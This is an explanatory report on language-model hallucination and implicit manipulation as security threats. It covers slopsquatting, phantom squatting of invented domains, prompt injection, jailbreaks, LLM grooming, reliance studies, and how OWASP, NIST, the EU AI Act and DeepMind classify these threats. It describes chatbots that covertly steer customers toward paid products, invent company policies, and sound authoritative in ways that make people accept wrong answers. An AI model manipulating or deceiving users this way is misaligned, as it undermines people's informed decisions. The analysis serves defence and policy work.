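# Hallucination and implicit manipulation as security threats from language models

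## What are hallucination and implicit manipulation, and how do they differ from a technical attack?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions, write and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. Some of the harm these systems do requires no break-in. A model may hallucinate, presenting something false or unsupported as fact although nobody asked for a falsehood. An answer may also manipulate implicitly, influencing the reader's beliefs or choices through what it selects, stresses or suggests, without stating its aim. Security specialists have mostly studied a different problem, the technical attack, in which someone makes a system depart from the intent of its operator, the person or company that runs it.

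### How a model produces text

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and the program then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely. A model can therefore give a fact correctly 99 times out of 100 and get it wrong once, as Russinovich, Salem and colleagues explain in *The Price of Intelligence*. They also describe how an early mistake can lead the model to write text that supports it, because each new token has to fit the ones before it. If the answer to "Is the sky blue?" happens to start with "No", the model may then give an elaborate explanation of why the sky isn't blue.

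This procedure does not include checking a record of what is true, and training does not supply one. The training examples are ordinary text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that no statement in them is labeled true or false. Models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open, so their false sentences are usually as well formed as their true ones. Many chatbots now search the web or a company's files before they answer. This gives the model better material, but it still writes each sentence by the same procedure.

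### Hallucination

Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for output unrelated to the source sentence. Work on automatic summaries widened the term to any passage that the original document did not support, even if it happened to be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces this history to the now-standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the model received, and extrinsic ones, which add something that the text cannot confirm. Suppose a homeowner asks for a summary of an installer's quotation for a heat pump. If the quotation offers a five-year guarantee and the summary says ten, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary adds that a nonexistent government grant will pay half the bill, the hallucination is extrinsic, because nothing in the quotation supports or refutes the claim.

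Chatbots often answer without a source document, which makes it less clear what their answers should agree with. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, uses the training data as the standard for extrinsic cases. By that standard, an answer that was correct when the model was trained but is now out of date is not a hallucination. Russinovich and colleagues, by contrast, list outdated training data among the causes of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains the narrower use of the term by distinguishing factual truth, which requires an outside authority to judge, from hallucination, which concerns only whether the answer matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

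The narrow definition suits a researcher who wants to isolate a fault in the model. The broad definition, which covers any false or unsupported output, is more useful for security because a wrong answer does the same harm to someone who acts on it even if the error came from old data. Anything invented, such as the grant or a name, source or quotation, is fabricated content, regardless of who or what caused it.

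### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence meant to change a belief or an action, and it includes honest argument. A chatbot persuades a homeowner when it compares the running costs of a heat pump and a gas boiler, shows the arithmetic and recommends the pump. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls this rational persuasion, because it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

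Manipulation is persuasion by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The same chatbot manipulates the homeowner if it says that a caring parent would have signed by now and that the price goes up at midnight. Deception is the special case in which someone intends to plant a belief they think is false, as when a boiler company has its chatbot announce a coming ban on heat pumps that the company knows is made up.

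Implicit manipulation doesn't require false statements. When a homeowner asks a chatbot to compare heat pumps with boilers, it can describe three real heat pump breakdowns at length and leave out the repair record of boilers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of a person who wants to keep someone else off a plane and simply mentions recent crashes that did happen. Wording can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate, though philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating anyone. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) groups such chatbot behaviour into categories, including outputs that quietly reinforce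 a viewpoint and outputs that steer the user towards a particular choice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) claims that the most dangerous and effective kind of manipulation is influence whose target does not fully realise how it works, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

Manipulation can be open, although some theorists define it as hidden influence. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of baking before a viewing and subscriptions designed to be tedious to cancel. The targets often know what is going on. Much hidden influence is also innocent, since people make many sound decisions using mental shortcuts they never notice. Defining manipulation as "bypassing reason" is imprecise too, because it identifies the clear cases but leaves others in dispute. Graphic pictures of diseased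 lungs on cigarette packets work on the emotions and tell most smokers nothing new, yet few people would call them manipulative.

### Technical attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker mixes their own text with the operator's instructions, by typing it or by hiding it in an email or web page that the model will read, and the model acts on it. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get round the restrictions on what the model may produce. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of a model's training data and so shapes its later behaviour.

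Each of these can cause what Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation, in which a system is "forced to misperform against its intended objectives" and serves the attacker's instead. Their document expressly excludes failures that arise without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. An operator doesn't want a chatbot to invent a grant, but no one forces it to when it hallucinates one. The model generates plausible tokens, as it always does. With implicit manipulation, the operator may even be getting exactly what they asked for. In both cases the system can work as built, and the harm comes through what a person then believes and does, or what another program does with the output.

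A reader cannot tell from an answer's wording whether it resulted from a technical attack. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical attacker who intercepts a lawyer's request for precedents and changes it into a request for fictional ones. The lawyer receives invented cases, which the model could also have hallucinated without any attack. Because the cause here is a technical attack, the remedy is to secure the connection.

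Some researchers distinguish less firmly between hallucination and technical attacks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, class hallucination as a data security risk, alongside poisoning and prompt injection, because noisy or contaminated training data can cause it. Russinovich and colleagues attribute hallucination, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks to how language models operate. They may well be right about the common cause, but the defences still differ. Someone defending against injection looks for hostile text and tries to stop the model from obeying it, but when a model invents a drug dosage unprompted, there is no hostile text to find.

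### Three hard cases

Suppose an insurer instructs its chatbot to favour the most expensive policy and never to mention this. Akbulut and colleagues tested a similar situation in the laboratory by giving a model a covert goal. In one condition they told it to use manipulative techniques; in another they left the method open but told it not to invent information or deceive. The insurer's instruction is not a technical attack, because the system does what its operator intends and the customer is the one being manipulated. If an intruder altered the replies on their way to the customer, Derner and colleagues would class that as response tampering, an attack on integrity, even if the customer read the same words the insurer's chatbot would have produced.

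If the insurer rents the model from a developer who has built in restrictions against manipulating customers, and words its instructions to get around them, it jailbreaks the developer's model. The insurer is then carrying out a technical attack on the developer while also manipulating the customer, and fixing one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

When programmers ask a model which software package to use, it sometimes names one that does not exist, an error called a package hallucination. An outsider can then register that name and put hostile code behind it, a practice called slopsquatting. Vassilev and colleagues list four things that an attacker on a generative system may control: the training data, the queries sent to the model, the documents it reads while running, and the model's parameters. The registrant needs no special control over any of them and can find names to register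 by asking the model ordinary questions. The model gives the same answer before and after the registration, but the name now leads to a real package. That answer gives the programmer the false belief that the package was already there and fit to use. Once the programmer or an automated assistant installs it, a conventional attack begins against the programmer's computer.

The line between manipulation and a technical attack is hardest to draw for the propagandist who publishes pages for models to find. Doing this in bulk to influence models is called LLM grooming. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of data poisoning requires only that an adversary control part of the training data, not that they break into anything. By that definition, a thousand false articles on the propagandist's own website count as data poisoning as soon as a developer's software collects them for training. They also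 describe attacks on systems that look things up before answering, in which the attacker writes a document to produce a chosen answer to a particular question. Yet a chatbot that searches the web, finds an article and reports its claims is working as intended, and the article would mislead a human reader in the same way.

Whether a falsehood counts as a technical attack depends largely on how it reaches the model. Hiding instructions to the model in a page is prompt injection, and slipping a forged document into a company's private files is poisoning. If a public page only makes false claims and a chatbot repeats them in reply to a search, this is falsified content, because nobody has interfered with how the system works. Publishing false claims openly to influence future training data fits both categories. The propagandist has an attacker's purpose but uses only the means open to any publisher,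 so a definition based on the operator's intent cannot fully separate technical attacks from falsified content.

### Does manipulation need intent?

Unlike the insurer's model, a model can also acquire a slant that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, training text, including novels, is full of manipulative behaviour that a model can imitate. Second, when developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, they reinforce whatever raters approve of. This may include an authoritative tone that leads raters to accept wrong answers, which the paper offers as a possible explanation of why models sound so sure of themselves. Whether such a slant counts as manipulation depends on a question that philosophers were debating about people long before chatbots existed.

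An influential account of manipulation by the philosopher Robert Noggle requires intent. On this account, to manipulate is to intentionally influence someone's attitudes so that they fall short of a standard, for instance by making a belief false or a fear excessive. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards it as the most significant of recent attempts. A practical argument for requiring intent is that it separates a systematic pattern from a chance occurrence, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) holds. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that happens once on a covert, harmful action while trying out actions during training, and calling that manipulation seems too loose.

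Klenk replies that manipulation does not require an intention to trick. A shopkeeper may let software test many versions of a web page and automatically adopt whichever sells most. If the winning version relies on misleading design, the shopkeeper has manipulated customers without meaning to trick them. Klenk proposes indifference as the mark of manipulation. The influence must aim at some effect, and the means must not have been chosen in order to show the person reasons. This test can apply to a machine through the function its output serves. A "watch next" button meets the test if its function is to keep people watching rather than to help them judge what is worth watching. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also does not require intent, but it does require that the system's training objective reward the effect, which excludes mere error.

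A third group keeps the word "intent" but weakens its meaning. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They concede that there is no agreed way to establish this, and that a language model's picture of the world is hard to inspect. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers deriving intent instead from the designer, the purpose of the product, the user or the foreseeable effects.

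Accounts of manipulation that don't require intent seem more workable for language models. Investigators can examine what training rewarded and whether a slant recurs, but a finding about what a model intended would rest on unsettled theory. Even Akbulut and colleagues, whose definition includes "deliberately" circumventing reason, measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much people change their minds or actions afterwards (efficacy), neither of which requires proof of intent. The drawback of these accounts is that they are broad. Developers tune most chatbots to please, and much ordinary chatbot charm would count as manipulation on a strict reading of Klenk's test.

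On this view, a slant that nobody chose is manipulation if training favoured it because of its effect on people, and otherwise it is error or bias. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible either way. Deception still requires intent, so a hallucinated grant misleads the homeowner without being a lie. Russinovich and colleagues describe a borderline case, which they class as hallucination, in which a summary of the treatment for bacterial meningitis includes the antibiotic but omits the steroid that should accompany it. A doctor who relied on the summary would be misled by selection, much as in implicit manipulation, but nothing in the example suggests that the omission benefited anyone or served a training objective. If the developer had tuned the same program to increase a drug company's sales, and it then regularly left out the cheaper medicines, the omissions would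 be manipulation.

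## Why can a false or slanted answer be a security problem?

Security specialists usually begin with a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, who might gain by harming it, which channel they would use, and what damage they could do. For computer systems, they traditionally protect confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing tampering with data or programs) and availability (keeping the system running). *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats to language model systems under those three headings. A false or slanted answer rarely exposes a secret or stops a service, but it can damage integrity, mostly outside the system that produced it.

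### The threat model

A false or slanted answer can misinform people, for example by convincing a patient that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy. It can also distort decisions, such as which insurance to buy. It can compromise software if someone installs a malicious package that the model named.

An operator like the insurer can profit from a slant it ordered, and a propagandist can benefit when a chatbot repeats a false claim. Strangers with no connection to the model can also profit from its mistakes, as slopsquatters do, which makes hallucination more than a quality problem.

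The threat reaches users through the answer itself, or through a link or name in it. No spam filter checks the answer, and because users asked the question, they have less reason to suspect the answer than they would an unexpected email.

A chatbot's false answer can harm the company that uses it even when no outsider appears to profit. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI program for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them asked customer support why and received an email from "Sam", a chatbot, saying that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a "core security feature", as eWeek reports. Cursor had no such rule. The chatbot gave the same invented rule to several users, according to freeCodeCamp, and CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* describes people announcing on Reddit that they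 were cancelling their subscriptions.

### From an error to a threat

An outsider could profit from a slightly different mistake. Suppose a customer of an internet provider asks the support chatbot why their email keeps logging them out. The chatbot replies that someone abroad has tried to get into the account, and that the customer must confirm their password within 24 hours at a web address it supplies. There was no such attempt, the provider has no such procedure, and the address doesn't exist. So far this is an ordinary hallucination, and a customer who clicks the link gets an error page.

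Four conditions turn the invented warning into a threat:

- **Reliance.** The customer believes the warning and follows it.
- **Predictability.** The same error comes back often enough for an outsider to prepare for it. A fraudster opens an account with the provider, asks the same question fifty times, notes which address comes up most, registers it cheaply and puts a copy of the provider's login page there.
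- **Reach.** The same chatbot answers thousands of other customers, so one fake page can catch enough of them to repay the work.
- **Unchecked action.** Something happens before anyone examines the answer. This is most likely when the customer has an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent opens the page and fills in the saved password.

The fraudster wouldn't know which address to register if the chatbot made up a different one every time, and would have little reason to build the fake page if the chatbot served only a dozen customers.

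### How far people rely on false answers

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately give people wrong answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false advice. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and, separately, how participants could check the answer. Some had no means of checking, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could click one if they wished.

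Participants found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when its advice was as far-fetched as the claim about ginger and chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't detect emotions and can't make subjective judgements. A conversational style made people less likely to assume this about the assistant, and so more likely to trust it.

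Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to verify did so, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State, where Sundar works. The warning icon on its own did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Some of this difference may exist because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it. Participants also picked their question from a list, and they might take more care over an illness of their own. Still, the result is discouraging for the internet provider, because small print under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes works much like the icon, and an optional button would leave about half of the customers unprotected.

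People can also check a chatbot's answer with an ordinary web search. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could open a Google search with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

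Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers seems to have depended on habit. On every one of the six questions, 82 participants visited websites other than AI tools, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference. This weakens the hope that users will notice a suspicious answer and look it up.

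Visiting more of these websites was also not associated with better answers. This is partly because the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but not detectably so on questions the first chatbot got wrong.

Yazan and colleagues also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant, and warmth had no clear effect on accuracy, but the finding was in the same direction as Liao and Sundar's. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust it.

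A false answer can also replace an "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers picked details that their model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

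Money made participants with AI access slightly more willing to decline questions. They declined 8% instead of 2% when they gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question. People facing the same stakes without AI declined 41%. When the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it and no money was at stake, they declined just 1%. But ten cents is a weak test of how people behave when they might lose an account. A worried customer might check more carefully, or the 24-hour deadline might rush them.

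Using a chatbot can be sensible, but people often follow its advice even when it is wrong. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave correct or faulty advice. PsyPost reports that in the first experiment, people got about 46% right without the assistant, 71% with accurate advice, and about 31% with faulty advice. Shaw told PsyPost that participants who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Faulty advice still reduced accuracy in later experiments that added payment and feedback.

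Those two follow rates are close, which suggests that people's trust depended mostly on the assistant and only slightly on the particular answer. This is reasonable when the assistant is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues had to choose a weak model to get consistently wrong answers, because the stronger ones they tried (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were often right on all but the hardest question. Better models will mislead people less often, but they also give people more reason to stop checking, and the remaining errors are enough for a fraudster to exploit.

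### Which errors an outsider can predict

An attacker can exploit the wrong web addresses a chatbot gives because they follow patterns, even though the wording of its answers varies from one attempt to the next. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test in which the security company asked a model for the login pages of various brands. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* points out that the questions were routine, with no attempt to trick the model. The answers contained 97 different domains (a domain is the part of a web address that someone can register). Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. About a third of the domains were therefore wrong, but a user's chance of getting a wrong address may be different, because Netcraft counted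 each domain once however often it came up. A fraudster could still use such a list to find unregistered domains and register them.

*Phantom Squatting*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes attackers who register domains that language models invent. Unit 42 ran 685,339 queries about 913 brands on two models and collected 2.1 million addresses. It confirmed more than 13,229 as malicious, or about 0.6%, and found roughly 250,000 invented domains that nobody had yet registered. Forkast explains that models trained on similar data often invent the same addresses, so an attacker may be able to exploit several companies' chatbots with one registration. *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists stolen login details among the harms.

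Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the threat it describes, and a malicious page at an address that a model suggests doesn't prove that the attacker picked the address for that reason. But the case for predictability depends on whether an outsider can tell in advance which addresses a model will invent, not on the number of malicious pages. In one case, Unit 42 flagged a domain as a likely target 23 days before criminals used it in a phishing kit, a ready-made set of fake pages for stealing passwords. Defenders can make the same predictions and register or block the domains first, although buying all 250,000 would be expensive.

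An operator who orders a slant knows in advance how the answers will lean. If training has produced a slant that nobody chose, an outsider can discover it by asking many versions of a question, but may have no way to make money from it. If a chatbot happens to favour a company's products, the company benefits without doing anything.

### Reach and agents

A company's chatbot can repeat the same error to many customers, whereas a call-centre employee who invents a rule misleads one caller at a time, and the next caller will probably reach a colleague who knows better. General-purpose chatbots have a much larger audience. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT at least weekly, with one query in four seeking information. Even if the same error appears in only one answer in a thousand, it can therefore reach many people.

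There is less evidence for the condition about agents. In all of these experiments, a person saw the answer before acting, even if they accepted it without checking. When an agent looks up an address and logs in, its owner may never see the address. Unit 42 treats invented domains partly as a danger to the software supply chain, the outside components that programs download and depend on, because much of that downloading is automatic. None of its figures measure how often agents follow invented addresses in everyday use. The condition can also be met without an agent. A trusting customer who types in a password without looking anything up hasn't checked the answer either, although they could still notice that the page looks odd.

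### Does this stretch the word "security" too far?

Some researchers define security more narrowly. Moia and colleagues exclude safety, ethics and the consequences of misuse from their review and focus on attacks against the systems themselves. They also stress that defenders have limited resources and need to know which threats are most critical. If every wrong answer were a security threat, people who should be repairing a leaking database would also have to deal with minor errors, such as a chatbot getting the height of a mountain wrong. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, count misinformation among the security risks of language models, but they find no equivalent for it in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which does have an entry for prompt injection. They explain that misinformation comes from the way models generate text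 and not from a flaw in how someone built the software.

Another objection, a political one, is that people accept blocking, monitoring and secrecy for the sake of security that they would not accept for the sake of accuracy. In most democracies, people can lawfully say many false things and almost anything that is merely one-sided. An official who could declare a chatbot's answer about immigration or vaccines a security threat could suppress an opinion without arguing against it.

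Only errors that meet the four conditions qualify as security problems, and most errors don't. An error that occurs in only one conversation is not predictable. The wrong height for a mountain may be predictable and widely believed, but hardly anyone acts on it and nobody can profit from those who do. As this second example shows, the conditions have to be applied with the rest of the threat model. Anyone who calls an error a threat should be able to say who could gain, what that person would have to do, and what the victim would lose. By that standard, Cursor's invented rule was a costly customer service failure. It would have become a security problem if a fraudster had started selling Cursor's users a fake licence for a second device.

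This line holds well for web addresses, package names, telephone numbers and payment instructions. An investigator can ask a model the same question a hundred times, count how often it gives the same invented address, name or number, and check whether anyone has registered it. The remedies don't interfere with anyone's opinions. The internet provider can restrict its chatbot to an approved list of addresses, and the maker of an agent can stop it from entering a password at any other address.

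The line between security threats and ordinary errors is much less clear for other kinds of answer. Reliance and reach depend mostly on the chatbot, so everything a popular chatbot produces comes close to meeting both conditions. Both are also matters of degree, and nobody has established how much of either is enough. That leaves predictability as the main way to tell threats from ordinary errors, but it doesn't help with a deliberate slant, which is always predictable to the person who ordered it.

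If a chatbot regularly gives voters in one district the wrong polling date, a campaign that notices can send its opponents' supporters to ask it, and some of them will miss the vote. This meets the four conditions, and the election authority can confirm the right date. A chatbot that regularly slants its summaries against one party's tax plan may meet them too, and could conceivably change more votes. But no authority has a record of what a balanced summary would be, and treating the slant as a security threat would leave that judgement to security officials. In such a case, meeting the four conditions is a good reason to measure the slant and publish the results, but not enough to justify blocking the answer.

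## How do security standards, laws and AI developers classify these threats?

Standards bodies, lawmakers and AI companies classify false and manipulative output differently. Two cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and cites one in a filing, but the chatbot made up the case, which nobody wanted it to do. In the second, an insurance comparison site takes money from one insurer and has its chatbot steer customers towards that insurer's policies without mentioning the payment. The steering is deliberate, though every sentence the chatbot writes may be true.

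### OWASP's list for application builders

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks. Its first list for language model applications, in 2023, had a separate entry for overreliance, which means trusting a model's output too much. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* made overreliance part of a wider entry on false or misleading information that appears credible. OWASP names hallucination as a major cause, along with biased training data and incomplete information.

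Examples in OWASP's 2025 entry include an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed travellers, which led to a successful lawsuit against the airline, and legal cases that ChatGPT made up. Other examples are chatbots that present settled medical questions as still under debate, and coding assistants that recommend insecure or nonexistent packages. One of the entry's two attack scenarios is slopsquatting. The other is a scenario with no attacker, in which a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate, patients are harmed, and the company loses in court. OWASP calls this a breakdown of safety and security, using "security" more broadly than definitions that require someone to profit from the error.

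OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the new edition defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The 2025 entry mostly concerned people who trust fluent answers. The recommended defences changed accordingly, and include basing outputs on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before the system acts on them.

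Misinformation also rose from ninth place to seventh because OWASP changed how it ranks threats. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that for the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Practitioners placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, the widest gap on the list. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

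OWASP says the count of prompt injections is low because security teams work hard to stop them, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but it also makes the counts a poor measure of danger. Anyone can discover that a court case is invented by looking it up, while a successful injection may go unnoticed for months. The incident record is good evidence that false output often causes trouble, but weaker evidence that it does more damage than injection.

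The lawyer's invented precedent fits OWASP's entry exactly. The sponsored chatbot does not fit it well, although "incomplete" and "misleading" could describe its answers. OWASP writes for people who want their application to work properly, and the comparison site's chatbot already works as its owner wants. Better sources wouldn't help, since the chatbot's facts are correct. OWASP's separate list for agents has a closer match. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises a category called "human-agent trust exploitation", in which attackers use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to get people to approve unsafe or fraudulent actions. A sponsored agent that talks a customer into approving a purchase might qualify, but only if the site's owner counts as the attacker.

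### NIST's generative AI profile

The US standards institute, NIST, published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use these systems. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, 2024). One is confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, which it defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. NIST includes answers that contradict the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. It also warns about invented reasoning and citations that appear to support an answer, because they can make people trust the answer more. Its suggested actions include checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after deployment.

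NIST treats information integrity as a separate risk, which concerns the general supply of information. Generative AI makes it easier to produce and circulate content that hides uncertainty or does not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction, and propagandists can use it for large campaigns. The lawyer's false precedent is therefore a confabulation, while ten thousand false articles about a court would be an information integrity problem, even if a person had invented the story and the model had only rewritten it. NIST places overreliance under another heading, "human-AI configuration", along with emotional entanglement with a chatbot.

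Dividing the subject this way is useful because each part calls for a different remedy. A law firm can check citations, a news agency can record where a photograph came from, and a hospital can train its staff not to defer to the machine. Unlike OWASP, NIST places confabulation and information integrity outside its information security category, which covers hacking and attacks on the models themselves. This difference matters when an organization decides which department should handle the problem.

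No category in the NIST profile fits the sponsored chatbot. The information integrity category includes content that fails to distinguish fact from opinion, and the chatbot comes close to this when it presents a paid preference as neutral advice. But NIST wrote that category mainly to address misinformation and disinformation.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is binding law that deals directly with manipulation. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets all of several conditions. Because the ban covers use, the operator of a site that runs a chatbot can break the law even if another company built the model.

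**Technique.** The system must deploy subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes by too fast to notice. The Act's preamble describes the other kinds as techniques that impair people's autonomy or free choice, either without their awareness or in ways they notice but can't resist. A chatbot that hides a payment and leaves the better offers out of its comparison probably meets this condition. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether a slant that nobody chose would count. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 take a broad view and give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data.

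**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An investigator of the comparison site would want to know what customers choose when the same chatbot has no sponsor. If they would have bought the same policy anyway, the slant did not change their decision, although the site may still meet this condition if distortion was its objective.

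**Significant harm.** The distortion must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on its severity, scale and duration, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. A customer with a heart condition who buys a policy that excludes heart disease may have suffered significant harm, but one who overpays by €40 a year hardly has. The article also mentions harm to a group of persons, so a regulator could try to argue that €40 from each of a million customers is significant in total, but the wording doesn't settle whether small losses can be added together.

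According to the preamble, the operator need not have intended the harm, and common, lawful advertising is not manipulation in itself. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The invented precedent doesn't meet the first condition, because a model that produces a plausible case name by its ordinary procedure isn't deploying a technique on anyone. The hallucination may well distort a decision and can seriously harm the lawyer's client, but the word "effect" in Article 5 refers to the distortion and doesn't remove the need for a technique. The result would be different if a company knowingly designed a legal chatbot to invent precedents because confident answers kept its customers subscribing.

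The condition of significant harm makes Article 5 narrow. Its language about distorted behaviour closely follows the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, which has no such condition. That law also lists practices that are always unfair, including search results that conceal paid placement. It is debatable whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result, but consumer law poses a greater legal risk to the comparison site than the AI Act does.

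### The EU code of practice and what is in force

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that these companies can use to show that they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

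The code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, hosts a developer's framework with the same four categories.

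A signatory has to work out how its model could contribute to such harm, test the model, and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then has to apply safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. These duties fall on the model's developer. The comparison site is only a customer, and the developer could meet them all without knowing the site exists.

As of December 2026, both parts apply. The Article 5 ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the penalty rules followed that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models put on the market before those duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

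### Google DeepMind's threshold

Leading developers also publish frameworks for severe risks. They typically name a dangerous capability, test each new model for it, and commit to safeguards if the model has it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new evaluations of harmful manipulation, including some with human participants. This line of work led to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

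Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with people, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind classifies this as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. It calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

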